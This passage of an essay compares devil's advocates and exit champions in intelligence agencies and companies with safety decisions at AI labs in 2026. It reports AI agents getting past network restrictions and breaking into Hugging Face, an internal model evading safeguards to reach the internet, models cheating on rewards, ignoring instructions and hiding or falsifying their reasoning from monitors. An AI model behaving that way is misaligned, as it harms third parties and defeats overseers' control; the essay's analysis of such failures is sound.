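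A sincere dissenter with more specific evidence did no better. In late September or early October, a sergeant in Israeli signals intelligence, known as "V", emailed senior intelligence officers that Hamas's plan of attack was "no longer a plan only on paper", according to a paper by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States. A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

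Israel had both official and real dissent, so we can't conclude from Nemeth's experiments that it only needed to replace the first with the second. The official skeptic could reach everyone who mattered but argued from broad political trends, while the sergeant had evidence about the plan itself but could not persuade a lieutenant colonel. Comparing their warnings would have taken little effort, though it is easy to pick out the right two in hindsight. CTC Sentinel (2024) attributes the surprise to an accumulation of problems among both politicians and intelligence officers, so a different devil's advocate probably would not have prevented it.

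Al Majalla gives another reason the warnings had little effect. A unit that must contradict a good intelligence service will usually be wrong, so over the decades senior officials stopped listening. They could learn little from the mere fact that the unit objected, as with Essilor's early critic. The recipients in September 2023 also could not easily tell whether the officer believed his warning or was doing what his post required. The same doubt weakened the devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments.

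But the unit's success rate is a poor measure of its value. Suppose it objects to twenty assessments a year and is right about one. If checking an objection uses 1 unit of resources and ignoring the correct one loses 100, checking all twenty uses 20 units and saves 100. A skeptic who is wrong 95% of the time is therefore worth hearing if checks take little effort and mistakes do a lot of harm. The calculation changes if the only possible response is to mobilize an army, so a devil's advocate needs to propose a check small enough for the organization to make often. It would also help if the unit gave a probability with each objection, so that readers could tell an objection raised as an exercise, at 3%, from a serious warning at 40%.

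*Intelligence Supervision*, published by INSS, a security research institute in Tel Aviv, is Kobi Michael's review of a Hebrew history of the Israeli unit by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who had access to internal documents. The unit's official role gave it real advantages. It survived for five decades, far longer than either early critic lasted in France, and its head in 2023 could send a dissenting note to the whole leadership. But the unit's way of working strained its relations with the researchers it criticized, and those who attack every assessment risk losing touch with what the researchers have already said and done. Attempts to create something similar in Israel's foreign and domestic security services failed.

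Sternberg and his coauthors also find that the unit's effectiveness rose and fell with the intelligence chief's trust in its head. This appears to be a historical judgment more than a calculation. The influence may also run both ways, since a chief will trust someone who does good work. Even so, it means that the appointed skeptic still had to be credible with the person at the top, which was one of the five conditions that separated the French exit champions from the early critics.

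They judge the unit by whether it makes analysts compete over interpretations, not by whether its assessments come true. That is fair to a unit that ought to be wrong most of the time. But the unit could have met that standard in September 2023, when it offered a rival interpretation to everyone who mattered yet did not prevent the surprise. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* is more favorable, crediting the unit's contrary opinions with making a difference in several instances. A fair verdict would need to weigh those instances against the warnings people ignored.

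### Eli Lilly's Chorus unit

The American drug company Eli Lilly assigned people to test projects instead of opposing them. Its Chorus unit takes a potential drug from the laboratory to clinical proof of concept, the first good evidence in patients that the drug does what its developers hope. The unit aims to learn early and cheaply which candidates to drop. Owens, Raddad and colleagues (2015), in *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D*, describe Chorus as small and operationally independent.

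Pharmafile reported Lilly's early figures, which covered 17 molecules. Six produced positive results. Lilly said Chorus reached its decisions about 12 months sooner than was usual in the industry, at about half the cost.

If Lilly would otherwise have taken all 17 to the next stage of development, the early tests spared it 11 of those stages. They save money as long as

17 × cost of an early test < 11 × cost of the next stage,

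that is, as long as an early test costs less than about 65% of the next stage. Later trials are usually much larger and more expensive than early ones, so this is an easy standard to meet. The calculation assumes that all eleven really were bad drugs, though. If a small, cheap trial wrongly rejected one that would have sold for billions, that single mistake could cost more than all the savings, and nobody would find out.

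Lilly supplied these numbers, and the account by Owens and his coauthors is the unit's description of its own work. The comparison with "the industry" is also loose, because Chorus did not work on a random sample of drugs. According to Pharma Intelligence's *Lilly's Chorus Experiment*, Lilly's main research group was skeptical and even anxious about the unit, which was one reason Chorus joined with a venture fund to find more molecules to test. Six successes out of 17 understates what Chorus could do if the research group kept its best candidates to itself, and overstates it if the fund supplied unusually promising ones. A good test would assign similar candidates at random to Chorus and to the ordinary process, and follow both groups for a decade.

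Lilly expanded the model by setting up further units in Indianapolis and Britain and a joint venture in India, and offered their services to investment funds for a fee. The expansion suggests Lilly didn't think the model was failing, but Lilly was also selling the service, so it had a reason to describe it favorably.

Independent figures are lacking, but Chorus's design avoids several problems that weaken a devil's advocate. Its staff can report good news as well as bad, so their bad news carries information. They handle many molecules and still have a job when one fails. That security also helped the exit champions at Essilor and Lafarge. Chorus's staff also bring a trial result, which doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks they are sincere.

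This works well for drugs because a company has many candidates and broad agreement about what counts as a test. When a company has one large project, the people who test only that project may come to depend on it. Essilor did have an agreed test, the two-year durability trial, and could have had it run by people with no stake in the launch date, who would have had no reason to shorten it to six months.

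### When the role becomes a ritual

After the 1973 war, the United States also tried to create an official skeptic. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) uses declassified documents to describe the attempt. Within weeks, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wrote to Henry Kissinger that the agencies had to build in "an automatic challenge" to the consensus. His staff tried out a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, then spent most of the year on a formal proposal, which led to no new office or procedure.

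The staff had interviewed current and former intelligence managers, most of whom opposed the idea. Some said that the role pushes people toward ever more extreme positions, partly because everyone knows they are acting. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to think correct. Both objections are reasonable, and the first came a quarter of a century before Nemeth's similar findings. But a devil's advocate would have challenged these managers' own work. According to the proposal, the options they found most acceptable were generally those "least likely to have a real impact".

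That observation explains how the role turns into a ritual. People who help design a review of their own work will tend to accept a version that can't stop them. Such a review still reassures everyone else. Claver, in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence*, lists decision-makers' greater confidence in the intelligence they receive as one benefit of the Dutch system. That confidence is justified only if the devil's advocate would have objected to a bad assessment.

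Suppose that 10% of a company's project plans are bad. A serious reviewer rejects 60% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones. Among the plans that pass, the share of bad ones is

(0.1 × 0.4)/(0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 5%.

A reviewer who approves everything can do more harm than having no reviewer. The share stays at 10%, but executives who believe the reviewer is serious will think they have halved the risk, and may spend more on each plan than they would have without a review.

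An assigned exercise can still be useful. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth praises an investment firm whose staff, after choosing a stock, spend several days writing out why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about it. She compares the exercise to a clone of authentic dissent. It takes real work, and the firm does it while it can still decide not to buy. Her praise is based on her knowledge of one firm, and her doubts about devil's advocates on experiments. The two are compatible because people in the experiments listened to someone else play a part, while the firm's staff have to search for the faults in their own decision themselves.

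The resources such work requires are a reason to use it selectively. Even some of the managers who disliked Colby's idea thought a formal challenge might make sense when the country would suffer badly if the majority were wrong. For a company, the equivalent would be the few projects large enough to threaten it, especially those that nobody inside opposes. Where someone already disagrees, the experiment on escalation suggests that it is better to give that person a formal procedure to rely on than to assign a colleague who has no doubts to object.

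A company can find out whether its own reviewer has become a ritual by counting how many decisions the reviews have changed. If one plan in ten is bad and the reviewer catches 60% of the bad ones, the reviewer should reject at least 6% of all plans. The chance that such a reviewer would reject none of fifty is at most

0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 4.5%.

A count of zero can be innocent if people stop submitting weak plans once they know a serious reviewer will read them. But a company that gives this explanation should be able to name some plans that people withdrew.

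## What people at AI labs believe, and what a doomed AI project would be

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, employ people to judge whether their AI models are dangerous. These employees might want to stop a model's release, a training run, a training method, or the whole program of building more capable systems. OpenAI makes similar distinctions in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), stressing that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems".

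People can easily mistake a decision not to release a model for a decision to stop work on it. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it but was using it heavily for coding, generating data and long autonomous tasks. Anthropic said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release, so the news did not mean that the company had stopped anything.

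Release is also a late point to object. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

### Doomed when outsiders bear the loss

Essilor itself lost money on its lens, but the harm people fear from AI would fall largely on those who never bought the product or agreed to the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. The expected value used to judge whether an AI project is doomed therefore has to include effects on outsiders, or a profitable release would never count as doomed.

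Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Releasing a model is worth 10 to everyone together, of which the company receives 4. With probability p the release leads to a disaster that costs 10,000, but the company can lose at most 500, because by then it is bankrupt. The release breaks even when

for everyone: p × 10,000 = 10, so p = 0.1%;

for the company: p × 500 = 4, so p = 0.8%.

At a 0.5% risk, the release is good business for the company but still doomed. An executive who considers only the company's money will go ahead with it without any wishful thinking, so a dangerous release is not in itself evidence of collective belief.

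| Decision | Doomed if | What can go on after a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing one model | The expected harm exceeds the benefits, given the safeguards | The lab uses the model internally and trains its successor |
| A training run or method | The expected harm from training and using the models exceeds what they are worth, including what researchers learn | The lab trains other models in other ways |
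| The whole program | The world can expect to be better off if the lab stops building more capable systems | Other labs continue |

A training run may still have been worthwhile if the model is too dangerous to sell, since the lab may learn a lot from it. But a run can also do harm before the lab considers releasing the model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

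A method can be doomed even if researchers can repair each model it produces. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, earning rewards for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the rewards by cheating. Sources also told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. If models learn to hide their reasoning faster than researchers learn to detect that they are doing so, repairing the latest model only postpones the problem.

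The whole program is harder to judge, because stopping it does not eliminate the danger. No rival went on to make a composite lens that threatened the public after Essilor gave up, but an AI lab's rivals continue when it gives up. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10% if every lab carries on, 12% if the most careful one drops out, and 3% if they all slow down together. The careful lab would raise the risk by leaving, though everyone would gain from a general slowdown. The industry's joint effort can therefore be doomed, compared with that slowdown, even if the careful lab's part in it is not.

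### "Someone will build it anyway"

Amodei holds roughly this view. He writes that refusing to build AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He later called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

The crude version of the argument would excuse almost anything, but there is a better one. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that one lab's pause may not make anyone safer if the others carry on, and that the lab could lose its lead and years of progress. A lab that stays can influence the others. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, he says, "almost without fail". This is his own recollection,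 but there is also a public example. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company to the same step.

The difficulty is that a successful lab also speeds up its rivals, as Amodei admits. Say that the risk without the lab would be 12%, that its safety work and good example take off 4 points, and that the extra speed adds 2:

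12 − 4 + 2 = 10%.

If the extra speed adds 5 points instead, the total is 13% and the lab should quit. Nobody has measured either effect, and the people best placed to estimate them run the labs. Amodei also notes that setting an example works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so his argument is a stronger case for having a careful lab than for that lab being ahead.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has a different reason to continue. He writes that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to "build defensive systems against the dangers posed by other AI" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If attackers have models that can break into a hospital's computers in minutes, the hospital will need a defender that works as fast, and a lab that has stopped developing models cannot supply one. But every lab's models are the "other AI" that its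 rivals have to defend against, so the need for better defenses never ends. Pachocki seems aware of this, since he warns against making defense "an excuse for recklessness".

### Learning by releasing

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, gradually releasing more capable systems and learning from how people use them. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called it "a massive success" in an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the labs, reprints in his newsletter thezvi.

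The best case for it is that some faults are too rare to find in a laboratory. If a model does something harmful once in a million conversations, 10,000 test conversations have only about a 1% chance of revealing it:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

A failure that occurs about once in a million conversations will occur about ten times in ten million conversations with the public. If each case does little harm and somebody reports it, the lab learns something from the release that it could hardly have learned otherwise. But if a single case could be a catastrophe, the lab learns about the failure too late. Releasing models to find rare failures therefore becomes less suitable as models become more dangerous.

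Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, now regrets having helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing products with known flaws, which speeds up the release and teaches people little. Roon replied that if further scaling has turned out to be too dangerous, people will have learned that through iterative deployment. This reply credits the policy whatever happens, but it has some merit, because finding out that scaling is too dangerous is useful if the company then stops.

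Amodei makes a related argument about building models, whether or not the public uses them. He thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology with bacteria, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". His argument supports having built today's models, but not building much stronger ones before researchers have finished studying these. The break-in at Hugging Face, one of the two things that convinced Amodei that AI should slow down, also came out of internal work rather than a public release.

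### Solving the safety problems in time

In November, Amodei writes, "I believe it is possible to build AI safely," adding that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". He argues that the chance of disaster isn't fixed, but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Researchers also now have models that cheat and deceive, so they can test remedies on real examples.

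All of this supports the claim that safe AI is possible, but not that it will arrive before dangerous AI. In September Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His confidence seems to depend on getting that time, which is why he wants the industry to slow down.

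Others are less confident. Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Evan Hubinger leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said his company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

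David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in the autumn of 2026. He told an interviewer that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering problem, because the labs don't know how to do it, however hard they try. If he is right, nobody can promise a date for solving it, so a company can't notice that it has fallen behind schedule, as it could with an engineering project. Amodei's promise to stop would also be weaker than it sounds, because a long series of failures would show only that nobody had yet made AI safe. Someone who believes it is possible could accept every one of those failures and carry on.

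### Is it collective belief?

Shared conviction is likely at these labs, partly because someone who thinks that nobody should build more powerful AI is unlikely to apply for a job building it. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because they admired how it works, so they probably arrived with some faith in its strategy. This fits Van den Steen's account of how companies come to share beliefs. Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), describes some staff as having an almost religious faith in artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work).

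Robinson's account suggests that hiring has also narrowed the staff's experience. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he never knowingly met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. People from those fields might have brought different ideas of what counts as a warning. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic takes safety more seriously, but he has met people there who expect to "muddle through" because they are better at operations than their rivals. His impression comes from conversations he doesn't identify, and he has long argued that the labs underrate the problem.

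But Royer's term refers to a conviction that a project is bound to succeed, and the leaders of these labs keep saying in public that theirs might end in disaster. Altman has said that OpenAI's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The worry is not new. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls the night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague first felt sure they could scale up the training of reasoning models. They stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves and wondering how to alert people. OpenAI then built more of these models. Pachocki may remember that night as more solemn than it was, but if he remembers it correctly, he was aware of the danger when he continued.

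Lab staff also speak up. Fried and Mills (2026) report in *AI's rebellion phase* that researchers at OpenAI openly challenged their executives, and that several people still at Anthropic endorsed the concerns of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". By contrast, Essilor's lens had only one early critic, who soon gave up.

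The most direct evidence of doubt is Mills's report of November 24, 2026. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. People were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared executives would choose profits over safety.

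Mills describes her sources as familiar with the internal debates, and some of them worked outside the two companies. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter, so "many" could mean a majority of the researchers or a few dozen. An anonymous survey of everyone at both labs would show which. Even a few well-informed doubters would show that belief is not unanimous, and the companies' replies did little to contradict them. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead.

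So people at the labs do not share a belief that their work will turn out well. Many of those who stay may share a narrower belief, that it is better for their lab to continue than to stop alone, though the insiders who want to end training are an exception. This narrower belief could keep a project going much as collective belief did at Essilor, because bad news about AI in general does not weaken it. If the danger doubles at every lab, the 10% and 12% in the earlier example become 20% and 24%, and the careful lab's reason to stay grows from 2 points to 4. An Essilor manager had to explain away each fault in the lens, but someone at a lab can accept that AI is twice as dangerous as everyone thought and conclude that careful people are needed more than ever.

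That conclusion may be correct, but it needs testing against evidence about the lab, such as whether its models behave better than its rivals' and whether the rivals speed up to match it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during cyber tests, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One can't say which model is worse without knowing how many tests each took, but a lab that justifies its existence by being more careful than the others should want to find out.

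### Why sales give no warning

Essilor's managers found excuses for the lens's poor sales, but the sales figures eventually helped to end the product. AI labs see signs of success instead. In April 2026, Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue had tripled that year to $30 billion. That month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed facts from the previous sixty days, including that AI was the fastest-growing product category in history and that one company had a model too powerful to release to the public.

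These two facts are connected, because customers pay for some of the same abilities that make a model dangerous. A model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful both to engineers who want to fix them and to criminals who want to exploit them. Improving such abilities can therefore raise both sales and risk. A lab could still learn from its sales about faults that annoy customers, but not about harm that falls on other people or hasn't happened yet.

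Success also makes stopping more expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. A company with commitments like that needs customers for its next models. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes two weeks in which both labs warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models yet and filed to sell shares to the public. Some of this may be hypocrisy, but a lab would behave the same way if it sincerely believed that AI was dangerous and that it had to stay in front to make it less so. An outsider can't tell the two apart from the releases alone.

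Wrongly stopping or wrongly continuing would also be a much worse mistake for an AI project than for Essilor's lens. If Essilor had wrongly given up, people would have gone on wearing ordinary glasses. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. If he is right, people would die because of a needless delay. Wrongly continuing could do irreversible harm, whereas Essilor could have recalled any of the three versions of the lens it launched.

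A lab can't rely on the market to show when it should stop, so someone has to choose a stopping signal beforehand. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits and promise not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) explains that he would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and if training raises that probability to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5.

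This is a stopping rule for training, so it could take effect long before anyone has to decide about a release. Because it would apply to every developer who signed up, no lab would have to stop alone. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and two models with the same score may not be equally dangerous. The proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would check.

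## What safety staff at AI labs have stopped and failed to stop

In November 2023, three years before he proposed those limits, Jakub Pachocki quit OpenAI, or at least told colleagues he had. Mint's *Three senior OpenAI researchers resign after CEO Sam Altman ousted* lists him among the researchers who resigned on the day OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. The board failed to keep Altman out, even though it had the power to dismiss him, which no safety team has.

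### The board and Sam Altman

The board said that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications". According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Mint, he had also clashed with board members over how fast to develop AI, how to sell it and how to limit harm to the public. His main opponent was Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who was its chief scientist and sat on the board. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an Atlantic article in which Sutskever tells three board members that Altman shouldn't have "the finger on the button for AGI". The board had already learned of a breach of OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board protocols.

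Sutskever had most of what the early critics at Essilor and Lafarge lacked. He knew the work, people respected him, and he sat on the board, which had the power to decide. He had also reportedly collected twenty examples of Altman misleading executives (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). But 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back. Altman returned after five days, under pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025).

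The letter does not show that the staff put products before safety. The board never asked them to judge a safety problem, and the public reason it gave was about candor. Even Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team and seems not to have signed the letter, called on the board to resign. A signature is also poor evidence of what someone thinks when nearly all of their colleagues have signed.

An investigation later found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to pass information to the investigators. That could have kept evidence in Sutskever's favor from reaching them, though nobody knows whether more existed.

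The board's failure is better evidence about the limits of authority than about ending projects, because the board wasn't trying to end one, and a new chief executive might have built the same models at the same speed. A board can dismiss anyone, but it still needs people to run the company afterward.

### The Superalignment team

Sutskever and Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 they resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team, folding its work into the company's other research. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever wrote that he was confident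 OpenAI would build AGI safely, so only Leike's resignation was openly a protest.

Leike also complained that his team was "struggling for compute". According to Transformer, OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never got what it was promised.

The shortage matters because a safety team needs computing power to produce evidence. A researcher who suspects that a training method makes models deceptive has to train some models with it and some without it, then compare them. Without enough computing power, the researcher has only an argument, and arguments alone did not stop the lens or the filler. The same computers can train and run products, so a company has a commercial reason to keep its safety team short of them even if nobody wants to hide anything.

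Leike's dispute was about priorities and resources, not about stopping a particular model. He lost some of what he needed to find out whether a model should be stopped.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) about other departures that summer. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports his estimate that around 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He said those who left were "individually giving up" rather than coordinating. This is one former employee's estimate, and people leave jobs for many reasons. But if the most worried people were the most likely to leave, the average confidence of those who stayed rose without any good news. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, went to work on safety at Anthropic, so a rival gained some of the expertise OpenAI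 lost.

OpenAI also had a Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks such as AI helping people make biological weapons. Its first head, Aleksander Mądry, had resigned with Pachocki in 2023 and come back. OpenAI reassigned him in July 2024, and his successor stepped down within a year. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

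By April 2025 OpenAI had made a Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, responsible for safety governance. Regular turnover might help, since new managers helped to stop the lens and filler projects, but a leader who steps down after a year has less time to win allies like those the exit champions on those projects had.

### A dropped pledge and a new reporting line

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

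The usual argument against pausing unilaterally supports this change, but the decision now depends partly on other companies. Under the old pledge, a safety team only had to show that the safeguards were inadequate. It could now prove that and still be told that a rival is too close for the company to pause.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned that month with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but that is too general to count as evidence of a dispute over the pledge.

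In July 2026 OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that his teams would answer to Mia Glaese, a vice president and the head of alignment, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems under her. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the reason was that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

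This reason is plausible, and Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI wanted to weaken its safety checks to release products sooner. Safety staff who work closely with the people training a model will also learn more about it. The risk is that the same managers end up responsible for both finishing a model and judging whether it is fit to release. Keil and Robey's auditors thought separating approval from evaluation had helped turn failing projects around.

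### Two pauses and a canceled release

OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. About a month earlier, the company had discovered that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Business Standard reports that OpenAI stopped work again in September, pausing training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position.

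An incident provides much of the evidence and pressure that an exit champion would otherwise have to supply. Nobody can dismiss a break-in as speculation, and the victim may be complaining as well. OpenAI's safety staff may have argued for both pauses, but the incidents are enough to explain them, so neither pause is good evidence of the staff's influence.

Waiting for incidents is also a dangerous way to decide when to stop. Suppose that each serious incident has a 2% chance of being a catastrophe, and that a lab pauses and repairs the fault after every one. Over twelve incidents, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

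1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%.

The numbers are invented, but serious incidents were not rare in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists hacks of other organizations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some came to light only because somebody looked. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. Google disclosed its own cases after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. A lab that searches its records will find more reasons to pause than one that waits to hear from a victim or a reporter.

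The clearest case of safety work stopping something is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI canceled on September 28. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns "voiced by its researchers". The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that OpenAI considered the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports secondhand that Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests and shown more deception. If that is accurate, she publicly defended a decision to withhold a flagship model two months after the reorganization. Unlike Essilor's first critic, she had test results to point to.

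It is less clear who made the decision. The staff who ran the tests and explained the results may or may not have also pressed for cancellation. The model's faults were also bad for business, because customers don't want a product that ignores instructions. And OpenAI had something else to sell, since the next day it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price. Canceling a model that customers would have loved, with nothing to replace it, would be a much harder test of a safety team's influence.

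### Two resignations and three dismissals

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". He objected to the whole race to build more powerful AI. Other lab employees then spoke up. On September 10 Mikita Balesni, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. In his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz credits Coxon with the "tipping point" that led others to say what they already believed.

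Amodei published his call to slow down the same month. Coxon may have influenced its timing more than Amodei's views, since Amodei gives other reasons for them, beginning with how quickly AI had advanced since the summer.

David Robinson, the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned soon afterward and explained why in an October 3 Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next without the necessary care, and that its approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arose. Royer found something similar at Essilor. According to Voice of Sikkim, Robinson also thought iterative deployment made periodic failures inevitable.

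Robinson had overseen the reports on twelve major launches. OpenAI published the reports with its launches, so the twelve would not include a model that it held back, and the count can't show whether his reports ever stopped a launch. To measure the reports' influence, one would need to know how many models OpenAI delayed or changed while his team was writing about them.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, which shows that it does sometimes hold models back. That doesn't fully answer Robinson, because a company can withhold a model after finding a fault and still be too optimistic about the faults it hasn't found. Joshua Achiam, a former colleague who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team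 until the company disbanded it in February, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct". Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm and said the decision to speak was his alone.

At about this time, OpenAI also dismissed the safety researchers Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On October 1 it told the news agency AFP that an investigation had confirmed that three people, whom it didn't name, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Some of the violations involved an outside organization that evaluates AI models. After the researchers published their own account, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports. OpenAI did not say more specifically what the researchers had done.

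The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints a post in which he says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no examples and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies leaking anything.

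Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can break a rule about confidential material and also be an unwelcome critic, and a company can enforce a legitimate rule more strictly against people it finds difficult. In OpenAI's favor, it had tolerated public criticism for weeks. On September 11, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

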